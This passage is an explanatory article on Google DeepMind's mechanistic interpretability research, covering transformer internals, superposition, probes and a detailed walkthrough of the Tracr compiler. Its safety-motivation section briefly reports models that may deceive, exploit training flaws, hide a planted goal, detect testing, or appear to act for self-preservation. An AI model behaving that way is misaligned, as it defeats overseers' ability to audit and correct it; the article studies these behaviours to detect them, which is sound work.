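# Mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind, from Tracr to Gemma Scope

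## What the team set out to explain, and why its answers were hard to check

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a neural network's weights and intermediate calculations to explain how it arrives at its outputs. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an emerging sub-field that tries to understand a model by reverse-engineering its internal computations. Much of the work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which learn to predict text by training on very large amounts of it.

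Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has a mechanistic interpretability team. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presented a program that builds transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to a human-written specification. The team then tried to trace mechanisms in models that had learned from data. In 2024 it concentrated on sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal state into simpler parts, and released several hundred of them as Gemma Scope. In March 2025 it moved most of its effort to other work, after simpler methods did better in its own tests.

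The research exists because nobody writes a language model's algorithm. Developers design a training process, which adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts text well. Researchers can inspect every one of these numbers but do not know what they mean. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told the podcast AXRP (2023) that working out the algorithm resembles recovering source code from a compiled program.

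### The team

DeepMind had people working on interpretability well before Tracr. Tom McGrath told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that he joined its safety team in 2019 and began working on interpretability there. MATS's profile *Thomas McGrath* lists language models and AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program, among the systems he studied. Goodfire, the company he later co-founded, credits him with founding DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. That claim comes from a funding announcement, but it is consistent with his years at DeepMind. By 2022, DeepMind's alignment team, led by Rohin Shah, listed tools for understanding large language models as a current project.

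David Lindner, János Kramár, Sebastian Farquhar, Matthew Rahtz, McGrath and Vladimir Mikulik wrote the Tracr paper. Mikulik led the mechanistic interpretability work in early 2023, around the time Nanda arrived. Nanda had worked under Chris Olah at Anthropic, as he writes in *About Me*, and then independently. He told 80,000 Hours that he joined DeepMind expecting to be an individual researcher, but that the lead stepped down a few months later and he gradually took over. That puts the change around mid-2023. Of the eight researchers Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) credits with the autoencoders, only Kramár had also co-written the Tracr paper. The others were Tom Lieberum, Sen Rajamanoharan, Arthur Conmy, Lewis Smith, Nic Sonnerat, Vikrant Varma and Nanda.

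The team belongs to a larger group that works on catastrophic risk. In *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) call that group the laboratory's main team for technical approaches to existential risk from AI. They list its three "big bets" of the preceding year and a half as interpretability, ways of helping people supervise very capable systems, and tests for dangerous capabilities. Nanda still led the interpretability team in July 2026, according to *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026).

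### Why safety researchers wanted explanations

In the AXRP interview, Nanda listed several possibilities for a future system that appears to behave well: it may be aligned with what people want, it may have learned to deceive them, or it may have learned to exploit flaws in its training. Behavioural tests may not distinguish these cases, particularly since models can often detect when they are being tested, but examining the internal computation might.

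Finding a hidden goal is the clearest use of interpretability. In an exercise Nanda described to 80,000 Hours, Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed goal, then had several teams of researchers try to find it. Most of the teams succeeded, and the fastest had access to a sparse autoencoder. Marks and his colleagues could score the answers because they had planted the goal, but they could not have done this for a goal that arose by accident.

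Interpretability could also help after something has gone wrong. Nanda's team investigated a model that seemed to be acting to preserve itself and concluded that it was confused. Confusion and a real drive for self-preservation might produce the same visible behaviour, but a developer would respond to them very differently. Google DeepMind's announcement of Gemma Scope also mentions more ordinary faults, such as hallucinations, in which a model presents false statements as fact.

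How much any of this would help depends on how much work an explanation takes. Nanda told AXRP that an audit taking many researchers two years would be reasonably useful, and that a method that could tell in a day whether a model was deceptive would be more useful. He also raised the objection to his own field that understanding networks may help companies build stronger ones faster. His example was S4, a network design whose developers had compared it at length with a mechanism that Anthropic's interpretability researchers had found in transformers. He thought the benefits to safety probably outweighed this risk, but said he had no fully satisfying answer.

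### Inside a transformer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If we treat each word in "Michael Jordan plays" as one token, a good model will give "basketball" a high probability as the next token.

The model first looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. This vector is the starting state of the *residual stream* at that token's position. Each layer reads the stream and adds its own output to it. Lindner and colleagues compare the stream to a memory that earlier layers use to pass information to later ones. An *activation* is the vector that the model computes at a given place for a given token, such as the residual stream at "Jordan" after the tenth layer.

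Attention layers move information between positions. Each contains several *attention heads* that work in parallel. For every position, a head computes a set of weights over that position and the ones before it. At "plays", a head might give a weight of 0.1 to "Michael", 0.8 to "Jordan" and 0.1 to "plays" itself. It mixes the three vectors in those proportions, transforms the mixture and adds the result to the stream at "plays". If *x* is the table of residual vectors, with one row per token, the calculation is:

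`A = softmax(x · W_QK · xᵀ)`

`output = A · x · W_OV`

Softmax turns raw scores into positive weights that add up to one. Language models block each position from drawing on later ones. The matrix `W_QK` determines where the head takes information from, and `W_OV` determines what it copies. The layer's output is the sum of its heads' outputs, so researchers can study each head separately.

The attention layers alternate with *MLP layers* (for multi-layer perceptron), which process each position on its own. An MLP layer multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The intermediate numbers are the layer's *neurons*.

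These parts could produce "basketball" as follows. An early head copies information about "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". MLP layers at that position combine the two names and add information about the athlete, including his sport. A later head copies the sport to "plays", and the model's last step converts the vector there into probabilities for the next token. This is only a plausible explanation, and it would take experiments to find out whether a particular model works this way.

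### Features, superposition and circuits

Saying that the stream at "Jordan" contains "his sport" assumes that some pattern in the numbers stands for basketball. Researchers call a property that a model represents a *feature*, and they usually look for it as a direction in the space of activations. For example, the activation at "Jordan" might be roughly the sum of three units of a "basketball" direction, one unit of an "American" direction, and many other terms.

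*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) calls this assumption the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, concepts combine by addition, and the length along a direction gives a concept's intensity. The evidence supports the hypothesis for some concepts, but the stronger claim that models represent every concept this way is false for some models. The field still has no satisfactory formal definition of a feature.

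Early researchers hoped to find one neuron per feature, the simplest arrangement, but mostly did not. McGrath gives the example of a neuron in an image model that responds to both car wheels and cat ears. A likely reason is *superposition*, in which the model stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not at right angles to one another.

Three features in two dimensions are enough to show the effect. Draw three arrows of length one on a flat sheet, 120 degrees apart:

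- basketball: (1, 0)
- cookery: (−0.5, 0.87)
- French: (−0.5, −0.87)

You can measure how strongly a feature is present by multiplying the activation by that feature's arrow, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the results. If the text is only about basketball, the activation is (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for basketball and −0.5 for each of the other features, which should read zero. This error is called interference, and the network can remove it here by replacing negative readings with zero.

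Now suppose the text is about both basketball and cookery. The arrows add up to (0.5, 0.87), and both features read 0.5 instead of 1. If all three features are present, the arrows cancel to (0, 0), the same result as when none are. The scheme therefore works only when features seldom occur together, which is often the case in language. In Google DeepMind's example, a model will probably use the concept of relativity when answering a question about Einstein, but probably not when writing about omelettes. A real model has thousands of dimensions, which leave room for a great many directions nearly at right angles to each other, so the interference between any two can be small.

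Superposition also explains why interpreting neurons one at a time is misleading. If the two coordinates in the example were neurons, neither would correspond to a single feature. The second, for instance, would be 0.87 for cookery and −0.87 for French.

A *circuit* is the set of components that together carry out one behaviour. The best-known example continues a repeated sequence. Suppose a text contains "Michael Jordan" and later "Michael" again. At the first "Jordan", one attention head records that the preceding token was "Michael". At the second "Michael", another head, called an induction head, finds the position with this record and copies "Jordan" from it as the prediction. Nanda told AXRP that he and his colleagues at Anthropic first found the circuit in very small models, and then in every transformer they examined, up to about 13 billion parameters. Few known circuits are as simple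 or as widespread.

### Probes and steering vectors

With some methods, a researcher chooses a concept first and then looks for it in the activations. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that does this. To build one for harmful requests, a researcher runs the model on several hundred prompts, labels each as harmful or harmless, and saves an activation *a* from each run. Standard statistical software then finds a direction *w* and a constant *b* such that *w·a + b* tends to be positive for the harmful prompts and negative for the rest. Applying the probe to a new prompt takes little more computation than one dot product. Nanda points out that probes are much older than mechanistic interpretability.

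A probe shows that the activations contain information that separates the two groups, but not that the model uses it. That information may also differ from what the researcher had in mind. If most of the harmful examples happened to mention computers, a probe could score well by detecting computers. Sharkey and colleagues therefore stress choosing data carefully, and warn that probes find correlations rather than causes.

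A *steering vector* is a direction that a researcher adds to or subtracts from a model's activations to change what the model does. A researcher can make one from two prompts by running the model on "I love this film" and "I hate this film", then subtracting the second activation from the first. Adding the difference while the model writes a review should make the review more positive, and subtracting it should make the review more negative. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) discusses the same approach for concepts such as honesty and harmlessness. Because steering is an intervention, it gives evidence about causes that a probe cannot, although changing activations along one direction may change several features at once.

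### No ground truth

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and test the proposal. Testing is the difficult step. An engineer who reconstructs a program from its compiled form can sometimes compare the result with the original source, but a trained model has no original source. Lindner and colleagues write in *Tracr* that it is unclear whether an interpretation of a transformer has succeeded, because nobody knows the program the transformer has learned.

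A wrong explanation can seem well supported. A researcher who showed McGrath's neuron only photographs of streets would conclude that it detects car wheels, and each new street photograph would seem to confirm this. Expectations about how a task should be done are also a poor guide to how a network does it. Nanda once studied a small transformer that had learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. Instead of adding and carrying as a person would, the network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves. Researchers understood this method only in retrospect.

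DeepMind's safety researchers met a related problem when they examined methods for finding what a language model "believes". These methods search the activations, without labels, for a feature that behaves as truth should, such as by giving opposite values to a statement and its negation. Shah and colleagues report that many other prominent features also passed such consistency tests and misled several of the methods, so a feature could pass without having anything to do with truth.

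Researchers can partly check an explanation by using it to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, or by disabling a component and seeing whether the behaviour changes as expected. One explanation of how a model completes "Michael Jordan plays" is that it identifies the athlete and retrieves his sport. Another is that it associates the surname "Jordan" with basketball, whatever the first name. Disabling the head that reads from "Jordan" would damage the answer under both explanations. Changing the first name would help to separate them, but only if somebody had thought of the second explanation. In *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda told The Inside View that he grows uneasy when an experiment goes very well, and that he routinely tries to disprove his own hypotheses.

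The difficulty is greatest for the question safety researchers most want to answer, which is whether a model is deceptive. Researchers could explain many of a model's parts correctly and still not rule out deception, because it could lie in the parts they haven't explained. Nanda told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that he no longer expected interpretability, or any other method, to guarantee that a model is not deceptive.

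Even a modest claim about one circuit requires some confidence in the method that found it. The most direct way to gain it is to test the method on a model whose mechanism is already known. In 2022 few such models existed, and most were very small. Tracr was an attempt to produce models with known mechanisms on demand.

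## January 2023: Tracr turns programs into transformers

Tracr is a compiler that turns source code into the weights of a transformer. Given a short program that sorts a list of numbers, for example, it returns a transformer that sorts lists by the same steps. It calculates every weight directly, without training. Lindner and colleagues released Tracr with its code in January 2023 and presented it at the NeurIPS conference that year. Mikulik had proposed the idea, and Lindner led the project.

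### RASP, the source language

Tracr compiles programs written in the Restricted Access Sequence Processing Language (RASP), a small language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav proposed in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). Its operations follow the way information moves through a transformer. Weiss and colleagues wanted a simple model of how a transformer computes. Finite-state machines already provided such a model for recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time, but transformers had no equivalent.

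In RASP, a *sequence operation*, or s-op, is a function that takes the input tokens and returns a sequence of the same length. The simplest is `tokens`, which returns the input itself. Another, `indices`, returns the positions, counting from 0. For the input "hello", these return [h, e, l, l, o] and [0, 1, 2, 3, 4]. S-ops correspond roughly to the contents of the residual stream, which also has an entry at every position.

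*Elementwise* operations compute a new sequence one position at a time. For example, `3 * indices` gives [0, 3, 6, 9, 12] for "hello". They correspond to MLP layers.

To move information between positions, a program uses `select` and `aggregate`. The first takes a sequence of keys, a sequence of queries and a test, and applies the test to every pair. The result is a table of ones and zeros called a *selector*, with a row for each query and a column for each key. If the keys are [0, 1, 2], the queries are [1, 0, 2] and the test is "the key is less than the query", the selector is:

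```
1 0 0
0 0 0
1 1 0
```

`aggregate` then uses each row to average entries of another sequence. Given this selector and the sequence [10, 20, 30], it returns [10, 0, 15]. The first row selects only the 10. The second row selects nothing, so `aggregate` returns a default value of 0. The third row selects 10 and 20, which average to 15. Together, the two operations correspond to an attention head, and the selector corresponds to the attention weights.

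RASP also has a counting operation, `selector_width`, which returns the number of ones in each row of a selector. For "hello", a selector that marks every pair of equal tokens has widths [1, 1, 2, 2, 1], the number of times each letter occurs.

The language has limits that match those of a transformer. It has no loops whose number of iterations depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Each entry of a selector depends on only one key and one query, because an attention head scores positions in pairs.

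Weiss and colleagues could calculate from a RASP program how many layers and heads a transformer would need to run it. They then trained transformers of that size on input-output examples from eight tasks. On seven of the tasks the best model exceeded 99.5% accuracy, and on a few the learned attention patterns resembled those in the program. They did not turn programs into weights, as Tracr does, a step they described as beyond the scope of their work.

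### The six steps of compilation

The main example in Lindner and colleagues' paper is a program called `frac_prevs`. For each position, it calculates what fraction of the tokens so far, including the current one, are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line marks each "x" with a 1 and every other token with a 0. For each position, the second selects that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions, which gives the fraction.

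Tracr compiles a program like this in six steps:

1. It represents the program as a graph, with a node for each operation and arrows running from the inputs to the output. Here `is_x` depends on `tokens`, `prevs` depends on `indices`, and `frac_prevs` depends on both `is_x` and `prevs`.
2. It lists the values that each s-op can take. The lists are finite because the user chooses the vocabulary and the maximum input length in advance. For inputs of up to three tokens, `frac_prevs` can only be 0, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 1.
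3. It translates each operation separately into part of a transformer. An elementwise operation becomes an MLP, and a `select` with its `aggregate` becomes an attention head.
4. It assigns these parts to layers.
5. It joins the layers into one model, with separate dimensions of the residual stream for each s-op.
6. It converts the model into ordinary weight matrices.

Until the last step of compilation, Tracr represents the transformer in an intermediate language called Craft. Lindner and colleagues compare Craft to assembly language, which sits between a programming language and machine code. Craft names every dimension of the residual stream, so a layer can have an instruction such as "read `tokens:x` and write to `is_x`" instead of just a number in a certain row and column of a weight matrix. The names also make the compiled model easy to read, because every number in the residual stream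 has a label.

Tracr stores an s-op in one of two ways. A *categorical* s-op has a separate dimension for each value it can take, and at any position exactly one dimension is 1 and the rest are 0 (a one-hot encoding). A *numerical* s-op has a single dimension, which holds the number. The programmer chooses the encoding, and categorical is the default.

The encoding determines how Tracr builds an MLP. When the inputs and outputs are categorical, the MLP is a lookup table. If an operation combines two categorical s-ops, the MLP has a neuron for each pair of values, and a second matrix maps each pair to its output. A neuron for the values *i* and *j* can calculate ReLU(*xᵢ* + *yⱼ* − 1), which is 1 if both values are present and 0 otherwise. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For numerical inputs, the first matrix and the neurons identify which of several ranges the number is in, and the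 second matrix assigns an output to each range. Tracr can choose the ranges well because it listed the possible inputs in step 2.

Tracr must assign each part to a layer so that attention and MLP layers alternate and each part comes after everything it depends on. It places each part according to the longest path from the input to that part, then combines layers where it can. The resulting model is always correct but not always as small as possible. One of the paper's examples, `pair_balance`, subtracts the fraction of closing brackets from the fraction of opening brackets. It needs the `frac_prevs` calculation twice, but its model has no more layers than the model for `frac_prevs` because the two calculations run in parallel.

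Only the last step depends on a particular software library. Tracr splits `W_QK` and `W_OV` into the four smaller matrices that transformer code normally uses, and loads them into a model written in Haiku, a neural network library. The model is standard except that it has no layer normalisation, a rescaling of activations that most transformers perform.

### Running frac_prevs

Suppose the input is "x a c x". Tracr's models also require a special beginning-of-sequence token at the front, so the transformer receives "bos x a c x". The paper's compiled model has a residual stream of 14 dimensions:

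- six for the token: `tokens:a`, `tokens:b`, `tokens:c`, `tokens:x`, `tokens:bos` and `tokens:pad`, the last of these for a padding token
- five for the position: `indices:0` to `indices:4`
- `one`, which is 1 at every position and serves as a constant
- `is_x`
- `frac_prevs`

The first twelve dimensions hold the input, and the last two start at zero. At the position of "a", for example, the stream initially contains a 1 in each of `tokens:a`, `indices:1` and `one`, and zeros everywhere else. The index is 1 because the count starts from the first ordinary token, not from "bos".

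The first attention layer writes nothing, because the architecture always begins with attention but the program begins with an elementwise operation. The first MLP layer then computes `is_x`. One neuron is enough, since it only has to read `tokens:x` and pass the value on.

The second attention layer computes `frac_prevs`. At each position, a head averages `is_x` over the tokens up to that point and writes the average to the last dimension. The second MLP layer does nothing and is present only because the architecture puts an MLP layer after every attention layer. The model's output is read from the `frac_prevs` dimension.

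The two computed dimensions end up with these values:

| | bos | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x`, from the first MLP layer | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs`, from the second attention layer | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Ignoring "bos", the output is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. At the last position, for instance, two of the four tokens are "x".

In this model, no layer overwrites anything and no two s-ops share a dimension, so there is no superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to introduce superposition by compressing compiled models into fewer dimensions.

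### Building the attention head

The head in the second attention layer must give equal weight to all the tokens that `prevs` selects and no weight to the others. Tracr starts with what Lindner and colleagues call the *direct attention matrix*, which contains the results of the selector's test for every pair of values. For `prevs`, the test is whether the key's index is less than or equal to the query's index:

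```
           key:  0  1  2  3  4
query 0          1  0  0  0  0
query 1          1  1  0  0  0
query 2          1  1  1  0  0
query 3          1  1  1  1  0
query 4          1  1  1  1  1
```

This table fills the rows and columns for `indices` in a 14-by-14 matrix whose other entries are zero. A head scores a pair of positions by multiplying the query's vector, the matrix and the key's vector. Since each ordinary position has a single 1 among its `indices` dimensions, the score equals one entry of the table, which is 1 if the token is selected and 0 otherwise.

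The scores then go through softmax, which causes two problems. Softmax gives some weight to every token, however low its score. With scores of 1 and 0, the difference in weight is quite small, so unselected tokens would noticeably affect the average. The weights must also add up to one, so a head cannot represent an empty row. If no token is selected, all the scores are 0 and all the weights are equal. According to DeepMind's documentation for Tracr, an empty row would then have the same effect as a full one. In the earlier example with [10, 20, 30], the second row would produce 20, the average of all three numbers, instead of 0.

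The beginning-of-sequence token solves the problem of empty rows. Tracr adds a number β to the matrix, in the row for `one` and the column for `tokens:bos`. Every query has a 1 in `one`, and only "bos" has a 1 in `tokens:bos`, so "bos" receives a score of β from every position. With β = 1/2, "bos" scores more than an unselected token and less than a selected one. Tracr then multiplies the whole matrix by 100 to enlarge the differences between scores. This factor is called the inverse temperature. The complete formula is:

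`W_QK = 100 · (W_direct + β · x_one · x_bosᵀ)`

Here `x_one` and `x_bos` are vectors with a single 1, in the `one` and `tokens:bos` dimensions.

At the position of "a", `prevs` selects two tokens, the first "x" and "a" itself. Both score 100, "bos" scores 50, and the remaining two tokens score 0. Softmax raises *e* to each score and divides by the total, which gives each selected token a weight of:

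`e¹⁰⁰ / (2e¹⁰⁰ + e⁵⁰ + 2) ≈ 0.5`

The following table shows all the weights, along with those for a query that selects nothing:

| | bos | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score, two tokens selected | 50 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight | 10⁻²² | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Score, no token selected | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight | 1 | 2 × 10⁻²² | 2 × 10⁻²² | 2 × 10⁻²² | 2 × 10⁻²² |

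All the weights except the 0.5s are rounded, but the rounding errors are far too small to affect the result. Without the factor of 100, the two selected tokens at "a" would each get a weight of about 0.30, and the head would output 0.41 instead of 0.5.

The other matrix, `W_OV`, has a single non-zero entry, which copies `is_x` to `frac_prevs`. The head therefore writes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 at "a". When a query selects nothing, the head takes its value from "bos", where `is_x` is 0, so it writes the default value of 0. In `frac_prevs` this happens only at "bos", since every other position selects at least itself.

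### Counting and sorting

An attention head can average but cannot directly count. If every selected token has the value 1, the average is 1 whether the head selects two tokens or ten. To implement `selector_width`, Tracr again uses the beginning-of-sequence token, this time with β = 1. The score of "bos" then equals that of a selected token, so if the selector picks *w* tokens, the head divides its weight equally among *w* + 1. Tracr sets `W_OV` to copy `tokens:bos`, which is 1 at "bos" and 0 elsewhere. The output is therefore the weight on "bos":

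`x = 1 / (1 + w)`

The next MLP layer recovers the count by calculating *w* = 1/*x* − 1. It can do this with a list of ranges because *x* can only be 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. The same layer clears what the head wrote at "bos", which leaves that position in the state later layers require.

The trick comes from Weiss and colleagues, who implemented `selector_width` in RASP. They showed that counting requires an additional head without a beginning-of-sequence token. They suggested this might be one reason trained transformers often attend to tokens that only separate pieces of text.

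Once a transformer can count, it can sort. The program `sort_unique` sorts a list of different numbers. In condensed form, it is:

```
target_pos = selector_width(select(tokens, tokens, <))
sort = aggregate(select(target_pos, indices, ==), tokens)
```

(The paper prints `<=` in the first line, but its explanation counts only smaller tokens, and with positions that start at 0 the program needs `<`.)

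A number's place in the sorted list is the number of smaller numbers in the input. If the input is "bos 3 5 4 2", the first attention layer and the first MLP layer calculate:

| | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller numbers in the list (*w*) | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Output of the attention head | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 |
| `target_pos`, from the MLP | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

In the second attention layer, each position copies the token whose `target_pos` equals that position's index. Position 0 copies the 2, position 1 copies the 3, and so on, producing 2, 3, 4, 5. The second MLP layer is empty. The residual stream in Lindner and colleagues' example has 25 dimensions, including one for the head's intermediate result.

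Tracr's method is only one way for a transformer to sort, and a model that learns from examples may use another. Weiss and colleagues' RASP program for sorting required two layers, but the transformers they trained with one layer sorted almost as well. Average accuracy was 99.8% with two layers, 99.0% with one, and 99.9% with one layer and twice as many heads. Attention in the single-layer models was fairly uniform, and the models seemed to count how often each of the 100 possible tokens occurred and work out the sorted list from the counts.

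### Restrictions on the language

Tracr does not accept every RASP program. It makes three changes to the language, each because of something an attention head cannot easily do.

Tracr requires a beginning-of-sequence token because of the problem of empty rows, and it requires each s-op to be labeled categorical or numerical because of how heads calculate scores and averages. Keys and queries must be categorical so that the direct attention matrix can have a separate entry for each pair of values. If both were single numbers, the score could only be a multiple of their product, which cannot test whether they are equal. Averages require numerical values, because averaging the one-hot vectors for 2 and 4 gives half of each, not the vector for 3. A head can therefore copy categorical values only if it never selects more than one token at a time. `sort_unique` meets this condition because no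 two numbers share a target position.

The third change is that programs may not combine selectors with "and", "or" and "not". In the original RASP, a programmer can write a selector that marks a pair of positions if either of two tests succeeds. Weiss and colleagues' sorting program does this to handle repeated numbers. It puts one token before another if the first is smaller, or if the two are equal and the first appears earlier in the input. Without the second test, the two 3s in "4 3 3 4" would have the same target position.

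Lindner and colleagues make repeated numbers distinct by adding a small multiple of each token's index to its value, so that "4 3 3 4" becomes 4.0, 3.2, 3.4, 4.6. They then sort as before. This takes one more attention layer and one more MLP layer, and the residual stream in their example grows from 25 to 50 dimensions because the new sequence can take 25 different values.

Like RASP, but unlike ordinary language models, Tracr also lets each position attend to later ones by default. Users can turn this off, but may then have to change their programs. `frac_prevs` becomes simpler because the transformer already excludes later tokens. Weiss and colleagues' method for finding the length of the input stops working because it needs information from the end of the input.

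### Why "or" does not fit into one head

Some logical combinations of selectors are easy to build. For "not", Tracr could reverse the test. For "and", it could add the two direct attention matrices, so that a token that passes both tests would score 2 and any other token would score at most 1. Setting β to 3/2 would place "bos" between these scores, and after multiplication by 100 the head would give weight only to tokens that pass both tests. Lindner and colleagues credit Gurkenglas, a user of the forum LessWrong, with pointing out a mistake in their earlier account of "and".

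In ordinary logic, "and" and "not" are enough to express every other combination, including "or". Kramár, who worked out the theory for the paper, showed that this is not true of attention heads. The matrix for "and" produces the right weights only after softmax. The scores before softmax are 0, 1 and 2 instead of 0 and 1, so they are not suitable inputs to another operation.

For example, suppose that each token is a playing card, that the model stores its rank and suit as separate categorical s-ops, and that a head should select every card with the same rank *or* the same suit as the query. The query is the queen of hearts, and the input is the queen of spades, the three of hearts and the queen of hearts. Each card should get a weight of 1/3. If we add the matrices for "same rank" and "same suit", the first two cards score 1 each, but the queen of hearts scores 2. Once the scores are multiplied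 by 100, the queen of hearts gets almost all the weight.

No other matrix would work either. A head's score is always a sum of terms that each depend on one property of the query and one property of the key:

`score = a(query rank, key rank) + b(query rank, key suit) + c(query suit, key rank) + d(query suit, key suit)`

A matrix can set the values of *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* freely, but cannot add a term that depends on three or four properties at once. At a high inverse temperature, cards that should share the weight equally must have equal scores. This leads to a contradiction in three steps:

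1. When the query is the queen of hearts, the head must select every heart. The queen of hearts and the three of hearts must therefore have the same score. These keys differ only in rank, so changing the key's rank from queen to three must leave *a* + *c* unchanged.
2. Now compare the queen of spades with the three of spades, for the same query. These keys also differ only in rank, and *a* and *c* do not depend on the key's suit. The change in *a* + *c* is again zero, so the two spades have the same score.
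3. The head should select the queen of spades, which matches the query's rank, but not the three of spades, which matches neither its rank nor its suit. It cannot do this if they have the same score.

Lindner and colleagues' general result concerns two selectors whose keys and queries are stored separately. It shows that a single head can implement "or" only if one of the selectors always gives the same answer, or if each selector's test splits into one yes-or-no question about the query and another about the key. For example, "the query is a heart and the key is a queen" splits in this way, but "the query and the key have the same rank" does not, because which keys pass depends on the query's rank. Lindner and colleagues did not determine whether "or" is always possible when both tests split. The result may not apply if the selectors share some of their inputs, or if certain combinations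 of values never occur.

A programmer can get around the problem by storing the properties together. If the model had a single s-op for the whole card, one selector could test for "same rank or same suit", since the direct attention matrix would have an entry for every pair of cards. This requires more dimensions, because the number of ranks is multiplied by the number of suits. Storing 13 ranks and 4 suits separately takes 17 dimensions, while storing them together takes 52.

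Tracr could make this change automatically, but Lindner and colleagues chose not to include it. The change would use more dimensions and add MLP layers that do not appear in the program, and a selector in the code would no longer correspond to exactly one attention head in the model. The compiler can combine two selectors only when they use the same keys and the same queries. Even so, the team wrote programs for every task in Weiss and colleagues' paper. The largest compiled model they illustrate checks whether two kinds of brackets balance, and has eight attention layers and eight MLP layers.

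## What compiled transformers were used for, and where they fell short

Lindner and colleagues proposed Tracr's models as test cases for interpretability methods. They also wanted to use the models to study one phenomenon at a time in a network they otherwise understood, as they did with superposition in their paper.

### Compressing a compiled model

To induce superposition in a compiled model, Lindner and colleagues trained a single matrix, *W*, to compress the residual stream from *D* dimensions to a smaller number, *d*. Every layer writes its output to the stream through *W* and reads through the transpose of *W*, which expands the stream back to *D* dimensions. All other weights stay frozen, so training can change how the model stores its variables but not the layers that process them.

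The quantity that training minimises has two parts, with equal weight:

`loss = L_out + L_layer`

`L_layer = Σᵢ (hᵢ − ĥᵢ)²`

`L_out` compares the final outputs of the compressed and original models. It is the squared error for numerical outputs and the cross-entropy, a standard measure of error in predicted probabilities, for categorical ones. `L_layer` compares the output of each layer *i* in the original model, *hᵢ*, with the same layer's output in the compressed model, *ĥᵢ*. Without `L_layer`, training would not penalize a compressed model for reaching the right answers by different intermediate steps.

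The first program tested was `frac_prevs`, which calculates the fraction of "x" tokens. The compressed model did the task essentially as well with about six dimensions as the original did with 14, but performance fell with fewer than six.

Lindner and colleagues then looked at which variables were kept in a version with eight dimensions. The program's essential variables, `tokens:x`, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, mostly had their own dimensions. The dimensions for the letters "a", "b" and "c" disappeared, which does no harm because the program only checks whether a token is "x". The five position variables shared dimensions, in directions that were not at right angles. Earlier work on superposition would predict this, because each token has only one position and the five variables therefore never occur together.

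Principal component analysis, a standard compression method, gave a different result because it keeps the directions along which the data vary most, regardless of the task. If the four letters are equally common, `tokens:a` varies as much as `tokens:x`, so the method has no basis for dropping one and keeping the other. *W* could separate them because its training depended on the model's calculations.

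The directions for `is_x` and `tokens:x` partly overlapped in the compressed model. These two features carry nearly the same information, and one is computed from the other. This finding went beyond the earlier work, which had mostly examined independent features.

### Right answers by another route

The second program was `sort_unique`, which sorts a list of numbers with no repeats. The compressed model's accuracy was nearly perfect, but its layers did not produce the same outputs as the original's. Lindner and colleagues compared these outputs using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, and the average stayed around 0.8.

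They traced the difference to `target_pos`, each number's place in the sorted list. The compressed model seemed to use a single dimension, with larger values for later places, instead of a separate dimension for each possible place. It had switched from a categorical to a numerical encoding, even though `L_layer` penalised any departure from the original.

This is a serious problem for a test case. If a researcher used an interpretability method on the compressed model and correctly found that one direction encodes the target position as a number, checking that answer against the program's labels would count it as wrong. Measuring the model's accuracy doesn't reveal the error in the labels, and the only way to correct them is to reverse-engineer the compressed model, which a compiled model should make unnecessary. Lindner and colleagues called the result a setback for adding compression to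 the compiler, but they also saw an opportunity in it, because such discrepancies might show how networks naturally represent a calculation.

### A minimum bar

Without compression the labels are exact, but the models are unlike anything that training produces. Lindner and colleagues list several differences:

- RASP programs return a definite output, while a language model returns probabilities for the next token. Many components of real circuits only raise or lower some of those probabilities, and RASP has no way to express this.
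- RASP's selectors are all-or-nothing, so compiled heads cannot use graded attention patterns.
- Each variable keeps its dimensions through the whole network, even if only one layer uses it. Real models probably reuse dimensions.
- The weights are hand-designed, and each variable lines up with individual coordinates of the residual stream, so a researcher can read the variables off directly.

A better compiler could remove some of these differences, for example by rotating the residual stream so that single coordinates no longer reveal the variables. But compiled models will always be simpler than learned ones, and Lindner and colleagues doubted that anyone would ever compile a full language model. They concluded that success on compiled models should be treated as a minimum requirement for a method, not full validation.

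Compiled transformers work as a minimum test only if good interpretability methods can pass it. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) explicitly assumes that any method able to interpret trained transformers should also be able to interpret Tracr's. Lindner and colleagues were less sure, since a method might rely on a property that real models have and compiled models lack. The first substantial test on Tracr models produced such a case.

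### Testing automated circuit discovery

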